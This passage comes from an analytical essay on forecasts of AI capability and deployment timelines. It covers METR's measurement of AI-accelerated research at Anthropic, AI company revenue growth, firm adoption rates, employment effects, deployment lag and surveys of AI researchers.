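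The forecasters disagree widely about how late the automated coder might arrive, which their medians don't show. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance for after January 2050 and Lifland for after October 2070. Halstead had lowered the model's 90% chance of an automated coder by 2035 to 80%, because he thought the model was overconfident. All these figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

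### Measurements from inside the companies

Until recently, the only evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies' own staff and models. Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude does, and publishes the results as an R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean equally faster progress, since agents may take over tasks that were never holding research back.

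The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. In October, its agents succeeded only 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that the intern is not yet dependable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

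Staff surveys have produced the highest figures. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions. METR (2026) also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately. Timing the work has become harder too, because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

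METR got closer to an independent measurement with its 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on benchmark scores for models the company had not released. Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought it plausible that overall progress on well-specified tasks was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

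If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, and the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would make the pace 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI |
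| Staff are 12 times as productive | Anthropic employees, in informal polls |
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast | calculated from METR's estimates |

The 12-fold and 1.7-fold figures conflict less than they seem to. If AI can speed up half of the research process, making that half 12 times faster multiplies total output by 1.8. The one-half share is made up for illustration and the polls are unreliable, so this arithmetic does not confirm either figure, but it shows why a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of research would require a much larger increase in employees' own productivity.

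The estimate could still be far off. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers easily checked tasks. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like an acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

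Readers cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Critics also question METR's independence because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR did reach at least one conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

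The investigation found that AI still works mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times. A one-year outlook also does not cover what happens when growth in computing power slows.

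Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promises that Anthropic will provide its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

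### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the post's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
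|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the loop | 2027 |
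| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Several also assume that a trend observed while AI was assisting people will continue until AI can replace them. The straight-line and exponential methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

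The last method also relies on the few simulated histories that matched an unlikely result. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. So unlikely a result may mean that the model's structure or the measurement is wrong. The forecast dates became later when the forecasters also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not establish why their model had not predicted the November result.

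The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group assumed less speed-up from AI before that point. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecast dates earlier because of evidence of such a speed-up. The forecasts are thus very sensitive to the size of this speed-up, which outsiders have measured only once, at one company.

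Mowshowitz takes the loop seriously but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil argues that AI won't speed up AI research enough to make automation arrive much sooner. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is around 2045, based partly on AI's economic record rather than its benchmark scores. AI companies earn a small fraction of what employers pay for remote work, and closing that gap would take years even if their revenue grew very fast.

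He also thinks that agents lack abilities that are harder to build than the reasoning they already excel at. People find it easy to stay on track through a long project or cope with an unfamiliar situation because evolution refined those skills over a very long time. They find mathematics hard because it is too recent for evolution to have done the same. AI may therefore need far more compute to learn these everyday skills than to solve difficult equations. Past advances came with huge increases in compute, and developers cannot keep up that growth for long after 2030.

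Erdil thinks automated researchers would not get around this limit, because research needs compute and data as well as labour. AI companies hired more researchers in the same years that they bought more chips, so their history cannot show how fast algorithms would improve if only the number of researchers grew.

METR's finding is the most direct evidence against that last premise, since progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But a 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with a bottleneck, because output in the coding example could rise that much and never exceed twice its original level. If AI's contribution passed a factor of 2 and kept rising, Erdil's position would become much harder to defend.

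Recent revenue also weakens Erdil's economic premise. If the growth Todd describes continued, the revenue of leading AI companies would approach the size of the remote labour market in the early 2030s. Erdil can answer that such growth rarely lasts, and customers may be paying for help with their work rather than to automate it.

The evidence on missing abilities is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks that tested research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, unlike the open questions on which agents failed in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

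Even if Erdil's median is right, it leaves room for a date before 2040, as the invented broad forecast with the same median did.

### A small survey on rapid acceleration

Forecasters outside the AI companies have given lower odds of a large speed-up. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 people with experience in AI forecasting or research and 10 superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasts. They asked for the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

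The participants then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. So the groups had differed mostly over whether AI would succeed at such projects. Even assuming it did, neither group thought the acceleration likely. Both groups thought they would learn little from better results on day-long tasks.

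The experts gave more weight to a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Eighteen people are too few for precise probabilities, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants may also have misunderstood the definition of acceleration. The survey came before METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which is below the threefold threshold and measured against a different baseline. Participants might well give higher probabilities now.

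### What the loop does to a date before 2040

| Forecast | Date | Does it need the loop to strengthen? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI, from Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Yes |
| Automated coder, from the simple uplift method | 2028 to early 2032 | No |
| 80% time horizon of a work year, doubling every seven months | autumn 2031 | No |
| The same horizon if compute slows after 2028 | early 2036 | No |
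| Full automation of remote work, from Erdil | median around 2045 | No |

A forecast for 2027 or 2028 leaves little time for ordinary progress to supply the missing abilities, so it depends on AI soon taking over much of its own development. Even without that takeover, time-horizon projections imply that before 2040 AI will complete tasks that take a person a year of work, although completing long, well-defined tasks is not the same as matching a skilled worker. If AI does not speed up its own development enough, the earliest forecasts will be wrong, but those for the 2030s could still be right.

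AI research that is sped up by AI can also bring the date forward if the speedup stays constant. If growth in computing power slows after 2028 and AI makes the time horizon grow 1.7 times as fast from then on, the doubling time falls from 17 months to about 10. The 80% horizon then reaches a work year in early 2033 instead of early 2036, which gives employers three more years to adopt the agents before 2040.

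The feedback loop makes the largest difference if worker-level agents need a breakthrough such as continual learning. With the invented 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough, doubling the pace of the relevant research throughout would raise the chance of one by the end of 2039 from about 49% to 74%. But AI has so far sped up work with checkable results, and finding a new way of learning may depend more on judgement, which agents most lacked in open-ended research.

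## Deployment so far, and the lag between capability and wide use

Evidence about wide use has to come from sales, surveys of firms and employment records, because time horizons, test scores and models of AI research all concern what agents can do. So far, this evidence shows that people are adopting AI quickly as a tool, but very few employers are handing whole jobs to agents.

### What customers pay for AI

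*Run-rate revenue* is current revenue scaled to a full year, so a company that sells $5 billion of services in a month has a run rate of $60 billion. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to anonymous sources cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

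Anthropic and OpenAI count their sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why news outlets, including her own, gave OpenAI a run rate of $70 billion in September. Investors had wanted a figure comparable with Anthropic's. The two companies' combined run rate is therefore about $130 billion as they report it, or about $150 billion by Anthropic's method.

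Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure, because it counts actual sales.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (November) | about $81 billion (October) |

The revenue and growth figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the losses from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by about 48% in three months. Four such quarters in a row would multiply it by 4.8, but growth had already slowed. In the previous quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140%, enough on its own to raise the combined total by nearly 60%.

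OpenAI's run rate then stayed about flat for two months, and in November it was roughly 20% below the company's internal target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal report, attributes much of this to a weak reception for the GPT-6.2 model. Some customers may have gone to competitors, since Forlini notes that Google's newest model is gaining market share. Two flat months at one company are not enough to show that overall demand for AI has stopped growing.

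Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence of how many jobs it has replaced. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who mostly buy help with things they still do themselves. The same revenue total includes payments from an accountant who asks a chatbot about tax rules and from a firm whose agent closes the accounts unaided. OpenAI sells one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices and entering data. That is closer to replacing workers, but it covers only part of a clerk's work.

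### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Todd uses the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $100 billion a year in 2026, to forecast capability. According to 80,000 Hours, it grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. At a yearly growth factor *g*, the time from $100 billion to $10 trillion, a hundredfold rise, is

ln(100) / ln(g) years.

| Yearly growth | Years needed | Date, counting from mid-2026 |
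|---|---|---|
| 5.5x | 2.7 | early 2029 |
| 3x | 4.2 | autumn 2030 |
| 2x | 6.6 | early 2033 |
| 1.7x | 8.7 | early 2035 |
| 1.4x | 13.7 | early 2040 |

Revenue would have to grow by about 41% a year on average to pass $10 trillion before 2040. That is far below the recent growth rate, but very few companies have sustained 41% growth for thirteen years, and none has done so starting from $100 billion in revenue.

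Todd reads $10 trillion in annual AI revenue as a sign that AI can do most remote work, though he calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess. A threshold of $100 trillion is too high because it is close to the output of the whole world economy, and $1 trillion seems too low. White-collar workers earn roughly $25 trillion a year in wages, about a quarter of world output. AI companies would collect less than that even if AI did all of the work, because machines would make the work cheaper. Employers would still be adopting AI when revenue first reached $10 trillion, so the same AI would probably earn several times more once fully deployed.

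The $10 trillion revenue threshold could be wrong in either direction. Customers could pay trillions for tools that make workers more productive without replacing them, and firms already spend heavily on software and machinery. Fierce competition could also hold revenue well below $10 trillion even after AI had taken over most remote work.

Revenue is in one way a better guide to wide use than test results, because customers pay only for products they use or expect to use. A revenue projection therefore already includes the deployment lag. If AI companies earned $10 trillion in 2030, wide use would be well under way by then, however slowly firms had adopted earlier technologies.

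The companies' own plans assume that growth will slow. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Reaching it from a run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 requires growth of about 1.7x a year. Continued threefold growth would give about $500 billion. Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it good reason to choose a target it can beat, so it may expect more revenue than this. If the whole industry grew at 1.7x a year, its revenue would reach $10 trillion in early 2035.

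The growth could end sooner if agents master well-defined tasks but stay poor at everything else. Revenue would level off once customers had automated those tasks. Free models would then catch up with the best paid ones and reduce profits, leaving developers less money for the next round of research. Todd considers this the strongest case against rapid progress.

Finance is a nearer risk. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, and it has promised to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic is in a better position, with $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. Companies routinely put such warnings in filings, so the 2028 target is better evidence of what Anthropic expects.

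### How many firms and workers use AI

Adoption figures depend on what counts as use. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). The survey counts a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has given its bookkeeping to agents.

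If the odds of a firm using AI keep rising at that rate, half of US firms will use it by about the end of 2029 and 80% by about mid-2033. Those dates, which are for any use at all, suggest that most firms could be using AI well before 2040. But many small businesses have little computer-based work to automate, so growth may level off below 80%.

Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents that did most of a skilled job at a lower price should affect profits, so most of these companies are probably not using such agents yet.

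Only 15% of US workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts about AI and jobs. The true share may be higher, because some people think only of chatbots and overlook the AI inside other software.

### Employment so far

The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found a relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations of 13% in the first version of their study, 16% in a November 2025 version and 19% in an August 2026 update. They found little effect on older workers, and the title of the update begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

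AI may not have caused the whole gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers. The decline was no greater at firms that had adopted generative AI, which is hard to explain if AI was replacing people there. Other researchers have found that the mix of occupations in the US is broadly stable, and that wages in sectors exposed to AI have not fallen even though employment has lagged.

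Rising or steady wages alongside fewer young recruits would fit a pattern in which firms keep experienced staff and give them AI to do what juniors used to do. In that pattern, AI reduces junior hiring, but the agent takes over only some of a junior's tasks, and a senior colleague still directs and checks it. A worker-level agent would threaten the senior's job too, and these figures give no sign that this has started.

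### Where the gains get stuck

AI can help a great deal in controlled conditions. Tawil describes a randomised trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it at developing product ideas. The benefit is often smaller for the finished product than for the individual task.

Software provides the best evidence because agents are strongest there and developers leave detailed records. A study by He and colleagues found that code output doubled at a company that told its staff to use AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

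A simple calculation gives an idea of how much of the work AI left untouched. Let *s* be the share of the time needed for a release that goes into coding, and suppose that coding became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. Releases would then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

For this to equal 1.3, *s* must be about 0.36. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. Even if coding took no time, releases could rise by only 56%. This split is rough, because the 180% is an upper figure and more activity is not quite the same as faster work. Programmers may also have used AI for changes that no user needed.

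The number of releases may be low because agents cannot yet review code or decide what to build, or because managers won't let capable agents do this work. Only the second cause is part of the deployment lag, since the first requires firms to wait for better agents. The tests on open-ended work suggest that missing capability explains much of the low number today.

### Why adoption takes time

Even a capable agent needs access to the relevant information. Tawil points out that large organisations spread their data over dozens of programs, often in incompatible or incomplete forms, and that some of the most useful knowledge is not written down. Someone has to connect the systems, decide what the agent may see, and protect the agent from attackers who might trick it into revealing or changing records.

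Legal responsibility is another obstacle. The law has established ways to decide who pays when an employee makes an expensive mistake. When an agent makes one, it is much less settled whether the employer, the developer or the firm that installed the agent is liable. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules also restrict which tasks anyone without a licence can perform, so an agent as good as a solicitor could still need a solicitor's signature.

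An agent saves less money when employees don't trust its work and have to check it. Suppose a task takes an employee seven hours, an agent gets it right 70% of the time, and the employee redoes every failure from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the average task takes 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1 hours of the employee's time, a saving of about 40%. But if checking takes five hours, as it might for a financial model, the average is 7.1 hours and the agent saves nothing.

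If the agent succeeds 99% of the time but checking still takes five hours, the employee still spends about 5.1 hours on each task. Most of the saving appears only when the employer stops checking everything, and an employer will do that only after a long record of good results or with insurance against bad ones. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why an agent's test score can improve greatly before its employer gains much. According to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whom Tawil cites, reliability has also improved far more slowly than capability. They found OpenAI's models of late 2025 only modestly more consistent than those from a year and a half earlier.

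Firms also have to reorganise. If an agent writes reports in minutes but a committee approves them once a month, the reports still come out monthly. Managers must change the approval process, the division of work and often the way they charge customers. Some of the people who must agree to these changes would lose influence or their jobs.

A shortage of chips could add to the delay in the first years. Computing capacity looks sufficient by the late 2030s, and developers have already signed contracts for much of it. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of the cost to come due before the end of 2030. But if worker-level agents arrived suddenly, demand would far exceed the supply of chips. Developers would raise prices, and agents would spread first to the work that pays best. Employers of bookkeepers might get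 them several years later than law firms.

### Electricity, computers and photo labs

Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could lay out the factory floor to suit the flow of work, which often required a new building. Computers also took decades to raise measured productivity, a delay that economists call the *productivity paradox*.

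A forty-year lag would put wide use of agents around 2070 even if they became capable in 2030. But much of the delay in adopting electricity came from physical construction. Agents run in data centres, and firms can use them over existing internet connections, so a firm can try one without rebuilding anything. Computers are a closer comparison, though the early ones were expensive and firms had to train people to use them.

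Jobs can disappear faster than either case suggests. A Metaculus forecaster cites US photo-processing workers, whose number fell by half between 2010 and 2015. Their technology had become almost obsolete, so this may be near the upper limit for how fast employers cut jobs in an occupation. Still, the full lag was longer than five years, because consumers had started switching to digital cameras well before 2010.

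AI itself has sometimes been adopted slowly. Developers needed more than twenty years to produce reliable self-driving cars. Computer programs have read medical scans well in tests for years, yet demand for radiologists has grown, partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Several restaurant chains have abandoned trials of AI at their drive-through windows. In most of these cases the AI could not yet do the whole job, so they are better evidence that tests overstate capability than that capable AI takes decades to come into wide use.

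### Normal technology or a new colleague

Narayanan and Kapoor make the general case for a long lag in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a dependable product and getting organisations to change are separate steps. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the last step, they argue, because organisations change only as fast as people learn new skills and rewrite rules.

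People who expect a short lag reply that a worker-level agent would be easier to adopt than earlier technologies because it could adapt to the firm, as a good employee does. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor, but an agent that could read the staff handbook, ask colleagues where to find a file and learn the manager's preferences would need no new software and little reorganisation. Firms also already know how to take on remote contractors. Todd adds that AI becomes easier to deploy as it gets closer to fully replacing a worker, which could make revenue grow faster in the final stage.

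Much of the dispute depends on which delays are counted as missing capability and which as slow adoption. Scattered data, unwritten knowledge and awkward old software hold back today's agents, but new employees cope with all of them. An agent that cannot do so does not yet match a skilled worker, so the delay should be counted in the date of capability. Counting it again in the deployment lag makes the forecast date for wide use too late.

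Liability, licensing, lack of trust and resistance from people whose jobs are at risk would remain obstacles even with such an agent. They can last a long time where the state or a profession controls entry. They are weaker in software, marketing, design or back-office work, where a manager can usually decide alone to use an agent. Wide deployment requires use across many occupations but not all, so medicine and law could lag far behind without changing the date at which agents count as widely deployed.

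Competition also limits how long firms can wait to adopt agents. A new company can organise itself around agents from the start and undercut older firms that have not changed. The Metaculus forecaster who cites the photo workers expects such newcomers in many industries, but thinks they will need several years to displace their rivals. They have to win customers, and large buyers are often slow to switch.

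A lag of roughly three to ten years seems more likely than one of several decades, if agents can do most of a skilled job. The reply from those who expect a short lag is persuasive about reorganisation but much less so about responsibility for mistakes. No one has measured the lag for a technology that adapts to its employer, so this range is a judgement.

Economists tend to expect less upheaval. Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI could outperform all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals, as cheaply and reliably as people. The typical forecast was still that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work twenty years later, in 2050, down from 62% today. About half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

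These economists may expect slow adoption, or they may expect displaced workers to find other jobs, which would keep employment high even if agents were widely used. The study found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about when it would exist, so better measurements of agents would resolve only part of this disagreement.

### Employment forecasts to 2035

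Metaculus asks forecasters how US employment will compare with its 2025 level. The figures below are from 18 October 2026, when between 38 and 53 people had answered each question.

| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −1.9% | 0.0% | +1.6% |
| 2030 | −6.0% | −0.7% | +3.2% |
| 2035 | −12.8% | −3.3% | +3.5% |

The hub's main page gives only rounded medians of +1%, −0.5% and −4%. Both versions show almost no change until 2030 and a modest fall by 2035. The fall is larger relative to official projections that leave AI aside, in which employment grows by about 3% over the decade. When forecasters assume that AI stops improving, their median for 2035 is −0.8%, so most of the expected decline depends on better AI.

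Metaculus forecasters expect employment in office occupations to do worse than the average. Their median forecasts for the change by 2035 are −13% for financial specialists, −11% for software developers and −10% for lawyers and law clerks, compared with +13% for registered nurses. Their median forecast for the share of workers who will use AI every day by then is 66%.

A fall of 11% seems too small if agents will be doing most of a developer's job. The forecast is very uncertain, however, with a 25% chance of a fall of more than 31%. Lower costs could also increase demand for software so much that firms kept most of their developers, who would then spend their time directing agents. The forecasters expect developers' hourly pay to rise by 13%, which suggests that they expect something like this. Employment is therefore a poor measure of wide deployment, but the forecasts do suggest that most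 of this group expects neither rapid adoption nor mass replacement before 2035.

The forecasters give reasons to expect a lag of some years between capability and wide use. One expects slow adoption in the short run and is extremely uncertain about the next five to ten years, mainly because of how governments might respond. Another expects many jobs to include a long tail of tasks that AI learns late. Only a few dozen people take part, and Metaculus warns that these questions run longer than the ones behind its record of accuracy.

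### What a lag does to the chance before 2040

For agents to be in wide use before 2040, they must become capable early enough for the lag to pass by the end of 2039. Assuming no major pause, Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario by about the end of 2029 and a 30% chance to a slower one before 2036. The results below assume that the chance within each scenario is spread evenly over its years.

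| Deployment lag | Agents must be capable by | Chance of wide use before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | end of 2035 | 70% |
| 5 years | end of 2034 | about 65% |
| 7 years | end of 2032 | about 55% |
| 10 years | end of 2029 | about 40% |
| 12 years | end of 2027 | about 15% |

A lag of up to five years makes little difference to the chance of wide use before 2040, because Todd puts most of the probability on early dates. A ten-year lag would push all of the slower scenario past 2040. Todd is forecasting AI with transformative effects, which is probably harder to achieve than an agent that matches skilled workers, so his dates may be somewhat late for such agents.

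Since nobody knows the lag, a forecaster should average over several possibilities. Someone might give a 20% chance to a lag of two years, 40% to five, 20% to ten and 20% to forty, as with electricity. If the chances of wide use before 2040 under those lags are 70%, 65%, 40% and 0%, the overall chance is about 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 0%, or 48%. Dropping the forty-year case and sharing its weight proportionally among the others raises the chance to 60%. The estimate here depends more on how seriously one takes the comparison with electricity than on the choice between two years and five.

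The lag also probably depends on when agents become capable. If that happens in 2028, lawmakers, insurers and managers will have had little time to prepare, and adoption may be slow. If it happens in 2034, firms will have spent six more years connecting their data and learning to supervise weaker agents. With a ten-year lag in the fast scenario and a five-year lag in the slower one, the chance of wide use before 2040 is still about 65%, because the longer lag applies when capable agents arrive earlier and more years remain before 2040.

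For someone who expects capable agents later, even a short lag greatly lowers the chance of wide use before 2040. The invented broad forecast with a median of 2045 gave a 33% chance of capability before 2040. With a five-year lag, the chance of wide use by then is 16%, and with a ten-year lag it is 3%.

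## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say

The probabilities calculated so far each depend on a few explicit assumptions about computing power, agents or adoption. In surveys and on forecasting platforms, people weigh all these factors themselves and give a date or a probability. Some of them think AGI already exists, and others do not expect full automation until the next century.

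When Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasts in early 2026, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. That survey was already more than two years old, and AI Impacts, the research project that ran it, has since published a newer one that forecasts an earlier date.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The questions have hardly changed, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the results can be compared over time. The dates below are when the pooled forecast reaches a 50% probability.

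| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the newest results in September 2026. The dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

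Survey respondents estimated in 2016 that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 the estimate had fallen to 18 years. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

The probability by 2040 is more useful here than the median. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 37% by 2040. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, which gives about 12% by 2040 using the same method. In the 2024 survey, the median for HLMI is 2042, so the probability by 2040 must be slightly under 50%.

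Respondents were more optimistic about individual tasks. In 2023 they estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. They gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included coding a complete payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model without help.

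Even the newest survey answers are old for this subject, because the best agents' 50% time horizon grew about 26-fold between December 2024 and April 2026. Researchers would probably give earlier dates if asked today, but we can't tell from these surveys how much earlier.

The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

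In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, Grace argues that people underestimate how robust the method is. In 2023 she and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That check would reveal a shortage of students or of people from one region, but not whether people who expect AGI soon are keener to fill in a survey about it.

### Why two similar questions give answers decades apart

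In all four surveys, researchers put FAOL more than fifty years after HLMI, although the two milestones seem almost equivalent. The gap is already present in the raw answers, so pooling does not create it. Adamczewski lists the answers AI Impacts received in 2023 when it asked for the chance of each milestone within 20 years, or by 2043. The median answer was 30% for HLMI (every task) and 2% for FAOL (every occupation).

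The pooled chance by 2047 was 50% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 17% for full automation of labor (FAOL). The HLMI question's instruction to assume no major disruption to science can explain only part of this gap. If it explained all of it, respondents would have to think that disruption had a two-in-three chance of preventing full automation by then.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI question had no such introduction, so respondents may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest one.

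Answers to another question in the 2023 survey are closer to the HLMI forecasts than to the FAOL ones. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time to reach that level would be 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But these estimates each cover a single research area, so they leave out anything that makes a whole job harder to automate than its separate tasks.

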